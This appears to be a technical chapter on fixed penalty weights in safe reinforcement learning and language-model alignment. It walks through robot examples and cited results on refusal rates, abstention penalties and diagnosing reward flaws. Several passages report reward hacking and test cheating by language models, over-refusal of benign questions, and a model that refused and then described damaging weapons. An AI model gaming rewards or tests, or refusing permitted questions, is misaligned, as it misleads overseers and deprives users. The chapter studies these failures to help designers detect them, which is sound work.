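Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, measured refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of benign factual questions that a model seldom has a reason to refuse. They compared several training methods on a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

- Safe RLHF is Dai and colleagues' method with the adjusted weight.
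- Reward Soup trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages the two networks' parameters.
- BFPO and a simple "safety first" rule train directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model.
- Preference vectors are Liang and colleagues' own method. They train a helpful model and an unhelpful one, subtract the second's parameters from the first's, and add the difference to the original model. They do the same for harmlessness. One version trains these models directly on pairs of replies, and the other trains them by reinforcement learning on learned scores.

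| Method | Refusals of benign questions | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | 6.5% | 0.74 | −1.59 |
| Safety first | 6.7% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| Preference vectors, from pairs | 10.1% | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Reward Soup | 18.9% | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 21.2% | 1.58 | 5.44 |
| Preference vectors, from learned scores | 69.8% | 2.47 | 5.93 |

The last two columns come from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, with the harm score's sign reversed so that higher is safer. Safer models tend to refuse more, but the increase is mostly gradual. The table compares different methods, so it doesn't show how one method would behave as its weight changed.

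The model in the bottom row refused seven in ten benign questions, yet the reward model rated it the most helpful of the six. The same approach led to refusal rates of 71% on a smaller Llama model and 83% on Mistral-7B. Liang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which training exploits flaws in the learned score. Any front plotted with these scores would put a near-useless model at the best end of both axes.

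People ranked the methods differently. Liang and colleagues had participants order replies from four of the methods, then counted how often each method's reply beat the others. Safe RLHF won 32% of its comparisons on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness, while preference vectors from pairs won 78% and 52%. Safe RLHF gave up a lot of helpfulness for very little safety, which again suggests a model some way short of the Pareto front. It did even worse on Mistral-7B, with a helpfulness score of −3.69 against 0.45 for BFPO, so adjusting λ during training doesn't guarantee a useful model.

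The model from Dai and colleagues' first round produced another kind of half-measure. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, it said it couldn't answer, then discussed which weapons would do the most damage. Dai and colleagues describe such replies as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless. Like the robot carrying the pallet halfway across the site, the reply keeps the harm but isn't useful. For a single dangerous question, the only sensible options may be to answer or refuse.

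### A charge for wrong answers

A refusal is sometimes the right reply to a harmless question, because the model doesn't know the answer. Designers can encourage this by charging for mistakes. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + λ) > λ, so the model should answer if

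p > λ / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. A designer who wants answers only above 90% confidence should set λ to 0.9/0.1 = 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

This is a fixed weighted sum, with correct answers as the task return and wrong answers as the cost. Whether it leads to an extreme depends on how well the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model's chances of being right on ten questions are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, so it would get half right on average. One version of the model has an accurate estimate of its chance on each question, while another has only the 50% average.

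| λ | Confidence needed | Answers if it knows its chances | Right | Wrong | Answers if it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7 | 4.55 | 2.45 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

As λ rises, the first version answers fewer questions and reaches several useful compromises, just as the robot with ten addresses dropped its riskiest deliveries first. The second version cannot distinguish between questions, so it answers all of them below λ = 1 and none above it. A real model would fall between the two, and the better it can sort questions by its chance of being right, the more compromises a fixed penalty can select.

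It doesn't matter much if the model is overconfident, because the reward depends on whether its answers are correct. Suppose that a model behaves as if it were 90% sure about a group of questions but gets only 60% right. At λ = 4, each answer gets an average reward of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1, so training should teach the model to abstain on the whole group. If it could have answered some of those questions well, it would have to get better at telling them apart from the rest to recover them, because changing λ only affects whether it answers the group as a whole.

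Training can also get stuck with a model that always abstains. A model that starts out right 20% of the time loses 0.6 points per answer on average at λ = 1, so it soon learns that saying "I don't know" scores higher. Once it always abstains, it gets no further signal about which answers would have been right. The half-cheetah that learned to save torque before it learned to run may have gotten stuck the same way.

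Neither Dai and colleagues nor the researchers who followed up on their work trained a model with a penalty of this kind, so the sudden switch and the trap are predictions from arithmetic. Liang and colleagues came closest. They trained an extra preference vector for honesty, using comparisons that favour admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and added it to a small Llama model that already had helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. A learned honesty score rose from −1.17 to 0.35 and the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 2.27, while harmlessness fell slightly, from 3.59 to 3.37. These figures suggest the model didn't start abstaining from everything. But a model that refused 70% of benign questions also received top helpfulness scores of the same kind, so a count of the Llama model's abstentions would have been better evidence.

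### The shape of the front

In principle, the front between average helpfulness and average harm shouldn't have dents. Language models choose their words at random, so they are stochastic policies, and mixing outcomes can produce any average between them. The same holds for the share of harmful replies and the win rate against a fixed opponent, since both are averages over replies. A real language model can only approximate this mixing, though it has far more freedom than most robot controllers.

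Flat stretches could still cause trouble, because they make a model jump from one end to the other at a single weight. A similar jump can easily happen on a single question. Chittepu and colleagues' formula implies that as λ rises, the average harm score falls at a rate equal to the variance of the harm scores divided by the KL setting β. When β is small, a model that can only answer or refuse switches from answering to refusing over a narrow range of λ, much as the robot switched between fast and idle days.

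However, the model switches from answering to refusing at different weights for different questions. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix needs an answer more, and poses less risk, than someone who asks how to poison a neighbour. A model that can tell the two apart will refuse the second at a lower λ than the first. Over thousands of questions, these small jumps should add up to a smooth curve, and a designer can then reach most of the compromises along it by choosing the right fixed weight.

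The clearest measurements are consistent with this. In 2026, Chittepu and colleagues had an unchanged small Llama model write 20 replies to each prompt, then kept the reply with the highest R − λC. They set a series of limits on the average harm score and calculated the λ needed to meet each one.

| Limit on average harm score | λ required | Average harm score reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
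| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

Whenever the limit required a penalty, the average came within 0.15 of the limit. If the front had a large gap or a long flat stretch in this range, the model would have overshot some limits by a wide margin, just as a fixed weight has to produce the idle robot when the limit is 5.

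The weights also limit how much helpfulness could have been lost as harm fell. Moving from the second row to the third lowers the harm score by about 0.25. Since each row's replies score highest at that row's λ, the move must lower helpfulness by between 0.02 and 0.07 points. Moving from the fourth row to the fifth lowers harm by the same amount, but lowers helpfulness by between 0.15 and 0.41 points. Outcomes selected by a weighted sum always show this pattern of increasing loss, so it would appear even if there were dents between them. The lack of large gaps is more informative.

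This evidence covers only a narrow range. Choosing among 20 replies can't take a model far from its normal behaviour, and no weight could reach a limit of −5. Training changes the model itself, and the worst results in Dai and colleagues' sweep came from weights that probably changed it a lot. Liang and colleagues did alter the model's parameters, scaling two vectors to five strengths each, from −1 to 1. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly across the combinations. This shows that intermediate models exist and are easy to reach by adding parameter vectors, but not that training on a weighted reward would produce them.

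The measured shape of the tradeoff also depends on the judge. When Chittepu and colleagues scored replies with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, changing λ from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2 clearly changed the scores. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the same replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, its ratings hardly changed. Across all methods and weights, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores, so it seems to have rated one general quality twice. Dai and colleagues also used a GPT model to judge their seven weights. If it blended the two qualities in the same way, their plot would understate how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

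## How can a designer find out why an agent has gone to an extreme?

Suppose a newly trained delivery robot never leaves its dock. At least four faults could cause this, and each needs a different repair. First, there may be no weight that selects a compromise, so idling scores highest. Second, a suitable weight may exist, but the designer set λ too high. Third, training may have got stuck because the robot had so many near-misses in its first days that it stopped moving before it learned what a delivery earns. Fourth, the robot may have found a flaw in how the site measures one of the terms. For example, if the software counts a parcel as delivered whenever the hatch opens, the robot can stay at its dock and open the hatch repeatedly.

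These four robots look the same to someone watching from the corridor. The table compares each robot's score with the score a careful robot would get under the same reward. In three rows, the careful robot is the one that delivers 6 parcels a day, a version that some weights can select.

| Why the robot stays at its dock | Careful robot's parcels | λ | Trained robot's score | Careful robot's score |
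|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight selects the compromise | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The penalty is too heavy | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Training got stuck | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hatch openings count as deliveries | 6 | 1 | 50 | 2 |

### Scoring a compromise written by hand

A designer can find out whether the training or the reward caused the extreme by scoring a compromise policy with the same formula and comparing it with the trained agent. This needs no further training, because the designer can write the compromise policy by hand or have a person steer the robot through a few days' work. If the compromise scores higher, training has missed a policy that the reward favours, so the learning is at fault. If it scores lower, the reward is at fault, and better training would only produce the extreme more reliably. The original careful robot falls into this second case at λ = 1, where it scores −1 and both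 extremes score 0.

Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineers, describes the Optimization Verification test, which shows whether to work on the reward or the learning algorithm. His example is a program that learns to land a helicopter with the engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The designer calculates the reward for both flights. If the pilot's reward is higher, the designer works on the learning algorithm, and otherwise on the reward. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the program's, not the best possible. In his lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator first. If the program flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is the problem.

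By this test, the half-cheetah that stood still at λ = 0.1 probably did so because of a learning failure, since the fast run from unpenalised training scores higher under the penalised reward than standing still does.

The score has to count everything the algorithm maximises, including any discount or entropy bonus. In Mountain Car, the discount made sitting still the best policy, so a designer who left it out of the score would wrongly conclude that the learning algorithm had failed.

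Scoring the opposite extreme also helps. Suppose a robot trained at λ = 0.5 stays at its dock, and the compromise is the original careful robot, which delivers 3 parcels. The careful robot scores 1 and the idle robot scores 0, so training failed to find a higher-scoring behavior. But the fast robot scores 5, so a designer who fixed only the training would replace the idle robot with a reckless one.

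### Wrong weight, or no right weight?

A compromise that loses at the current λ might score highest at another. Since a policy's task return and cost don't depend on λ, the designer can measure them once for the compromise and for both extremes, then calculate all three scores at any λ. The careful robot with 6 parcels scores highest when λ is between about 0.67 and 1.5, so λ = 2 was too high. With 3 parcels, it doesn't score highest at any λ, so tuning λ won't help. These results depend on which extremes the designer measured, because a better fast policy than the one in the logs could shrink the range or eliminate it.

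When a range exists, the designer still has to decide which weight in it matches the risk that people would accept. Knox and colleagues applied a break-even calculation to driving rewards that works for any task with a safe default. It finds the chance of success p at which taking the risk scores the same as the default. They then convert p into kilometres per collision by multiplying the length of a trip by p/(1 − p) + 0.5. The first term is the number of completed trips for each crash, and the half is the distance covered on the trip that ends in the crash. With the earlier values of 10 points for a completed trip and −90 for a crash, p is 0.9, so on 10-kilometre trips the reward favours driving whenever the agent averages more than 95 kilometres per collision. To raise that threshold to 500,000 kilometres, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 500,000 points, which few designers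 would reach by making small adjustments to −90.

A penalty that large would keep almost any learner parked. Even at −90, a car that crashes on one trip in five averages −10 points per trip and should stay parked, while a car that crashes on one trip in twenty averages +5 and should drive. Knox and colleagues point out that the effect of a collision weight depends on how well the agent currently drives. So a car that stops moving early in training may be doing the best a bad driver can, and the designer can't conclude that the weight is too high for a good driver.

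### Training at several weights

A designer who has no compromise policy to score can train a separate agent at each of several weights and plot each agent's task return and safety cost against the weight. If both change gradually, fixed weights can reach compromises. If they jump, the designer should train more agents at weights between the two on either side of the jump, since a narrow range of weights there may still produce compromises.

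The weight at which behavior jumps also helps show whether the reward or the learning is responsible. If trained robots go from fast to idle near the switching weight of λ = 1, the reward explains it. If they are already idle at λ = 0.3, where working fast would score 7, the learning has failed. The learning has also failed if safety cost clearly rises as λ rises, because the best policy's cost never does. Each weight needs several runs with different random seeds, because chance alone can produce jumps.

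Sweeps need many more runs when there is more than one penalty. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and staying out of lava and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time each. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, all seven runs obeyed it and many also did well on the task. When they added the lava rule, 2 of 49 runs obeyed both rules and did well on the task. With all three rules, none of the 343 runs obeyed every rule and did well on the task.

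Those 343 failures could have several causes. The grid may have been too coarse, no weights may select a good policy, or training may have missed a good policy that scored highest. Roy and colleagues note that even a correct reward can fail, because deep reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. Taking one policy that obeyed all three rules and scoring it under each of the 343 weightings would have narrowed the possibilities with very little computing time.

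### Separate logs and single episodes

At λ = 1 the idle and fast robots both have a total reward of 0, so a designer who plots only the total can't tell them apart. The designer needs to log each reward term separately, along with an independent measure of what the term stands for, such as the number of parcels that customers sign for. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

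This is how the designer would catch the robot with the hatch, whose log shows 50 parcels on a day when no customer received one. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a real example from language models trained to reason about legal questions. The training reward, a proxy for good reasoning, measured surface features of the text such as its length. Over about 15,000 reward calculations it climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, so training would have looked successful to anyone watching only that reward. A separate measure of the true goal stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the reward averaged 1.02 and the measure of the true goal averaged 0.03.

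*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting both the training reward and independently measured performance, rather than only the gap between them, because the gap changes with the units of the training reward. Its warning sign is a training reward that rises while independently measured performance falls. Some exploits don't show this sign, because the agent was using them from the start or because they leave the quality of the work unchanged.

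To confirm a suspected flaw in a reward, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded episode that contains the odd behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Their example is an agent that drives in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly and never reaches its goal.

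The repair then depends on where the flaw is. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward, which the designer should rewrite, from a flawed environment, where the designer should fix the bug or add the missing restriction. The site could reward the robot for signed receipts instead of hatch openings, or make the hatch open only at a delivery address. In an experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the agent flew a plane in the video game Riverraid and earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents survived without flying by using a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on. Such an agent looks idle, but changing the weight on shooting wouldn't make it move.

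Closing one loophole can lead the agent to exploit another. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model to write programs using automatic tests that it could cheat in three ways. When they blocked two of these methods partway through training, the third came to account for 85% to 91% of all cheating. The designer therefore has to repeat the checks after every repair.

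Averages can also hide an extreme. The robot that mixed fast and idle days had the same average as the careful one, but a list of its daily totals shows two distinct groups. The designer should check the daily totals even when the averages look good.

### Restarting from the compromise

If the hand-written policy outscores the trained agent, the designer can start a new training run from that policy with the reward unchanged. If the agent stays near the compromise and keeps improving, this confirms that the original run was stuck, and the better starting point has also fixed the problem. If the agent drifts to an extreme, the reward is probably pulling it there.

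Drift is weaker evidence about which extreme scores highest, because an agent that learns in small steps only follows the slope near its starting point, as on the speed dial with the square-root cost. The restart can also fail because many algorithms train a second network to estimate future reward. If that network starts from scratch, its early errors can make a good policy worse within a few updates. Training the second network for a while before letting the policy change avoids this.

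### Why a weight that worked can fail later

As an agent improves, it can reach new outcomes, and a fixed weight may then select a different one. At λ = 1, the careful robot with 6 parcels scores 2 and both extremes score 0. Suppose new software lets the fast robot deliver 16 parcels with the same 10 near-misses. It then scores 6, so retraining at the same weight raises the site's near-misses from 4 a day to 10. Raising λ won't make the careful robot the best choice again, because the step from idle to careful gains 1.5 parcels per near-miss and the step from careful to fast now gains 1.67. The compromise has become unsupported, meaning that no weight selects it. If the software had instead improved the careful robot from 6 parcels to 9, the old weight would still have selected it.

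In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how agents' behaviour changes as they become more capable, using simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and measured each agent's performance on the true goal. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, performance on the true goal fell as the networks grew, and for four of those the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour.

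In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a motorway and is rewarded for a high average speed across all cars, although the true goal is short journeys. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left their own passengers stuck.

The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that fixed weights go wrong as agents improve. Four of the nine rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of those, which penalised lane changes too lightly, led to an abrupt change. The other three abrupt changes came from rewards that measured the wrong thing, left out a goal or covered only part of the road.

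In most of the tasks, the flawed reward and the true goal were still positively correlated, so good early results were no protection. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

In a 2026 experiment, Beigi and colleagues tracked a similar change while training a language model with 14 billion parameters. The pass rate of its programs rose to 86% on the flawed tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Sustained cheating began around step 164, so a designer who approved the reward at step 100 would have done so when its results were best. Cheating almost vanished after the researchers switched to the complete tests for 80 steps, but it became frequent again within 22 steps of returning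 to the flawed tests.

More capable models don't always make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, finds that stronger models have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never disappears. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions against inferring a general effect of size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

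An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests why the direction can vary. Two small language models went back to cheating after a period of solving problems honestly. On easier problems, the stronger model solved enough honestly that it never went back, but the weaker one still did. When the experimenters limited how many honest solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner. Their behavior depended on how much reward honest work earned compared with cheating, much as the delivery robot's choice depends on which way of working the new software improves.

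Hand-tuned weights are especially fragile. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually adjust the weights during short training runs and then train the final agent for longer, which makes it more capable than any agent they watched while tuning. They also note that a weight tuned with one learning algorithm may not suit another. The hand-written compromise is therefore worth keeping, because the designer can compare its score with that of each new version of the agent in minutes.

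## When is a fixed penalty good enough?

The version of the careful robot that delivers 6 parcels a day scores highest for any λ between about 0.67 and 1.5. A designer who guesses λ = 1 can be wrong by a third in either direction and still get that robot. Fixed penalties suit tasks like this, where some value of λ makes the compromise score highest and the best policy changes little as λ varies.

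A rough guess at λ also works for the robot with ten addresses. At λ = 0.7 it delivers seven parcels with 4.9 near-misses, at 0.6 it delivers eight with 6.4, and at 0.8 it delivers six with 3.6. If the limit of 5 is firm, the designer has to measure near-misses after training and correct λ, but each correction changes the outcome only slightly. On the speed dial with cost v², using λ = 1.1 when the correct weight is 1 gives a speed of 0.45 instead of 0.5. At the correct weight, that speed scores less than 1% below the best, because the score is nearly flat around its maximum.

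*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) extends the earlier result that a fixed weight can match a limit on a language model's average harm. The new limit is on how far the mix of perspectives in a model's replies may stray from a target mix, measured by KL divergence. Some fixed weight matches this limit for any tolerance above zero that is tight enough to matter, but in general no finite weight achieves a tolerance of exactly zero.

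### When any violation is too many

Some designers want no violations at all. Then one end of the front is the goal, and it doesn't matter whether the middle sags.

Suppose that a policy's average task return always lies between 0 and R. An episode costs 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so a policy's average cost is its probability of a violation. Suppose also that at least one policy never commits a violation, and that every other policy does so with probability η (the Greek letter eta) or more. A safe policy pays no penalty, so it scores at least 0. An unsafe policy earns at most R and pays at least λη on average, so it scores at most R − λη. That is below 0 when

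λ > R/η

With R = 10 and η = 0.01, any λ above 1,000 makes every unsafe policy worse than every safe one. Safe policies incur no penalty, so only task return separates them, and the one with the highest return is the policy the designer wanted. Optimisation researchers call a penalty exact when a finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint it replaces. Raising the weight further doesn't change the best policy.

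The bound is often much higher than necessary. If the designer knows a safe policy that earns S, any λ above (R − S)/η is enough, so a safe policy with a reward of 6 parcels lowers the threshold from 1,000 to 400. For the three delivery robots, if a violation is a day over the site's limit, η is 1 because the idle and careful robots never have one and the fast robot always does. The threshold is then (10 − 3)/1 = 7, which matches the earlier direct comparison of the robots. The bound also holds if the designer penalizes every violation, because the average number of violations is at least the probability of having one.

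Published thresholds have much the same form. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must reach a target without entering forbidden states, in a system without noise. The penalty for a forbidden state must exceed the reward for arriving. This is the R/η threshold with η = 1, because without noise a policy either breaks the rule or doesn't. To keep the agent from staying idle, the weight on running costs such as fuel must also be less than the arrival reward divided by the highest total running cost of a policy that obeys the rules. If arriving earns 10 and the safe trip that uses the most fuel burns 200 units, the weight on fuel must stay below 0.05, or the weighted fuel use on that trip will equal or exceed the arrival reward.

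Noise raises the threshold. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. They prove that the best policy is as safe as possible if the penalty exceeds

(highest step reward − lowest step reward) × D / C

Here D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish, so the numerator bounds how much task return can vary. C is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely, and it plays the same role as η. In the four-state example, C falls from 1 when moves are fully predictable to 0.02 when they are almost random, which alone multiplies the required penalty by 50.

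They also claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, which isn't always true. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that earns 1 and an unsafe action that earns nothing and incurs a penalty. Their formula requires a penalty above 1, but the agent already prefers the safe action at a penalty of 0.5.

### Why some violations survive every penalty

The bound applies only if there is a smallest nonzero violation probability, and a task with continuous choices may not have one. In the speed dial example, suppose a robot moving at speed v earns a task return of v and has a violation with probability v². The best speed is 1/(2λ), so at λ = 1,000 the robot moves at 0.0005 of full speed and has a violation once in 4 million episodes. A larger λ makes violations rarer, but no finite λ eliminates them.

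Whether a fixed penalty works depends on how much task return the agent can gain per unit of violation probability. When that probability is v², the ratio is 1/v, which grows without limit as the robot slows down. If the probability were 0.01v, it could still be as small as anyone liked, but the score would be v(1 − 0.01λ), so any λ above 100 would keep the robot still. Randomising doesn't get around the bound. A robot that follows an unsafe policy one day in a million has a tiny violation probability, but its score is a weighted average of the safe policy's score and a lower one, so the safe policy still scores higher.

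A theorem in *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a paper on safe driving agents, gives the general threshold for an exact penalty: the largest Lagrange multiplier in the constrained problem's solution. The theorem concerns penalties that apply only above a limit, but if the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, these are ordinary linear penalties. The multiplier measures how much return a slightly looser limit would buy. For the speed dial with v², loosening the limit from zero to one in a million buys a speed of 0.001, or 1,000 units of return per unit of risk, and a tighter limit gives a still higher ratio. No finite multiplier exists at a limit of zero, so no finite penalty is exact. (The theorem also allows a penalty equal to the multiplier, but at that value an unsafe policy can tie with the safe one.)

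*The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason within a worst-case cost limit, proves that as the penalty grows without bound, the best policy's probability of a violation becomes exactly zero, provided that some policy can meet the limit. If none can, every policy's score falls without bound, and no other method could meet the limit either.

When no policy is perfectly safe, a very large finite penalty can make an agent give up useful work for a tiny gain in safety. Suppose the idle robot has a 0.1% chance of a violation, because someone may trip over it, and the careful robot has a 0.11% chance and delivers 3 parcels. The idle robot scores higher once λ × 0.0001 exceeds 3, so any λ above 30,000 keeps the robot at its dock to avoid an extra 0.01% chance of a violation.

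When the only safe policy is to do nothing, idleness can be optimal. At λ = 1,000, a robot that delivers 3 parcels with a 0.5% chance of a violation scores 3 − 5 = −2, while an idle robot scores 0. If the manager means "never", the idle robot is the right choice. A manager who says "never" but would accept one violation in 200 days has set a stricter rule than they want, and a penalty derived from R/η will enforce that rule.

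### Late penalties, random policies and slow learning

A violation may also come long after the mistake that caused it. A car that enters an icy bend too fast hasn't crashed yet, but no steering can save it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for systems without randomness. It proves that if failure always follows within some maximum time once it becomes unavoidable, then with any penalty above some finite size, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and is also the best of the safe policies.

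The threshold can be huge, however, because discounting shrinks a late penalty. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the penalty for a crash 20 steps after the mistake must be about 8 times as large as for an immediate crash, and for a crash 100 steps after the mistake, about 38,000 times as large. In such tasks, it may be better to set the discount closer to 1, or to penalise the agent as soon as a crash becomes unavoidable.

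*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same reasoning for an agent that enters a permanent failure state and then receives a penalty at every step. Because the penalty repeats indefinitely, it can be small at each step. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough when failure follows within 10 steps of the mistake, and about 1.7 is enough when it can take 100.

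An entropy bonus encourages exploration, but it stops any finite penalty from ruling out failure completely and raises the penalty that a designer needs. Massiani and colleagues' 2025 study of such bonuses found that the penalty has to grow with the temperature β, because a high enough temperature eventually overcomes any fixed penalty. In the delivery robot example, if only days over the limit are penalized, the odds of a fast day against a careful one are exp((7 − λ)/β). Keeping those odds at one in a million takes a λ of about 21 at β = 1 and about 145 at β = 10.

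In the same study, a simulated one-legged robot received a penalty of 500 for falling and similar unhealthy states. At higher temperatures, training sometimes produced a robot that hopped forward, as intended, and sometimes one that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy. Standing still is arguably the most robust way to avoid falling, and the penalty gives the robot no reason to do anything else.

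A penalty above the threshold can in theory be as large as the designer likes, but a large one makes learning harder. Suppose λ is 1,000 and a half-trained robot has a violation in 1% of episodes. The penalty then varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 100 points, while an improvement in the robot's work may be worth one parcel. The robot needs about 10,000 episodes before the random error in its average score falls to about one parcel.

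Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava and a quarter of its moves were overridden at random. The agent learned more slowly with larger penalties and learned unsafe policies with small ones. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, although their theorem permits any larger one. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), who propose a rival method in *CSPO*, also complain that penalties often have to be large and need careful tuning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' own method sets the penalty during training, from the gap between the highest and lowest returns the agent has predicted so far. On a harder Safety Gym task, an agent trained this way collided far less often than agents trained with two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero, but it also earned less task reward.

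Their guarantee also stops at zero. If the designer accepts a small but positive risk, the ties described in the section on randomising return.

### When the designer means the price

An extreme outcome can also be correct when λ is a real price, like the insurer's charge that made the fast robot the right choice in an earlier example. A real price can also make the idle robot the right choice. Suppose a delivery robot's only harm is scuffing walls, and repainting each scuff costs the company the value of 1.5 parcels. If the fast robot makes 10 scuffs a day and the careful one makes 4, both lose money and the company should leave them at the dock. A designer who tuned the reward until the robot did some work would hide this useful finding about the business.

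Two questions help show whether a fixed penalty matches a manager's preferences. Is the tenth incident of the day exactly as bad as the first? And is a coin toss between no incidents and ten exactly as good as five for certain? The answer to both is yes for repainting, especially at a company with hundreds of robots, where only totals matter, but probably no for near-misses with people. A manager who sets a limit of 5 a day already treats incidents over the limit as worse than those under it.

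If an incident really is as bad as losing some fixed number of parcels, a small error in λ loses little value, even when it changes the robot's behaviour completely. Suppose the true value is 0.95 parcels per incident and the designer uses 1.05. Training selects the idle robot, which scores 0, but at the true value the fast robot would have scored 0.5, so the company loses the value of half a parcel a day. The loss can never be more than the error in λ multiplied by the difference in incidents between the two policies, which here is 0.1 × 10 = 1. A manager who finds the drop from ten parcels to none intolerable therefore either values avoiding an incident at far from one parcel or cares about something that this exchange rate leaves out.

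### Can one number express every goal?

Researchers disagree about whether a goal that a fixed penalty fails to capture could still be written as a single reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. In a related 2021 paper, "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues suggested that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

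Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate summarise the reply as arguing that agents with several separate rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that agents with one cannot, and that they may be a better foundation for general intelligence once safety and feasibility are considered. The reply's evidence is qualitative and partly biological. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about how to build intelligent systems, and neither position depends on whether λ = 1 is a good weight for near-misses.

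Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which goals satisfy Sutton's hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step can represent those preferences exactly when they obey five axioms:

- Completeness: any two options can be compared, even if the result is a tie.
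- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option.
- Continuity: if A is best, B is in the middle and C is worst, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: in the version without discounting, if two histories are equally likely, it doesn't matter which of them gets an extra step at its start.

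The first four axioms are the classic axioms of expected utility in economics. They guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth axiom, the reward no longer needs to depend on that history.

A limit on an average breaks independence. Suppose the site's limit were 5 near-misses a day on average. The manager would prefer the careful robot, which averages 4, to the fast one, which averages 10. If each is mixed half and half with the idle robot, the careful mixture averages 1.5 parcels and 2 near-misses, and the fast mixture averages 5 parcels and 5 near-misses. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the manager's preference reverses in favor of the fast one. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal. One can conclude that such a goal is incoherent, or that independence is too strict a requirement for a sensible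 manager. The theorem doesn't settle which conclusion is right, and Bowling and colleagues say their result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

A rule with absolute priority breaks continuity. If the manager puts "never go over the limit on any day" before any number of parcels, the careful robot is best, the idle one next and the fast one worst. Any gamble between the careful and fast robots with even a tiny chance of the fast one is worse than the idle robot, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the idle robot. Yet a fixed penalty above 7 still gives the careful robot, the manager's favourite, the highest score, even though it ranks some of the other policies differently. For example, it prefers a robot that is careful on 999 days in 1,000 and fast on the other to one that is always idle, while the manager's rule ranks them the other way.

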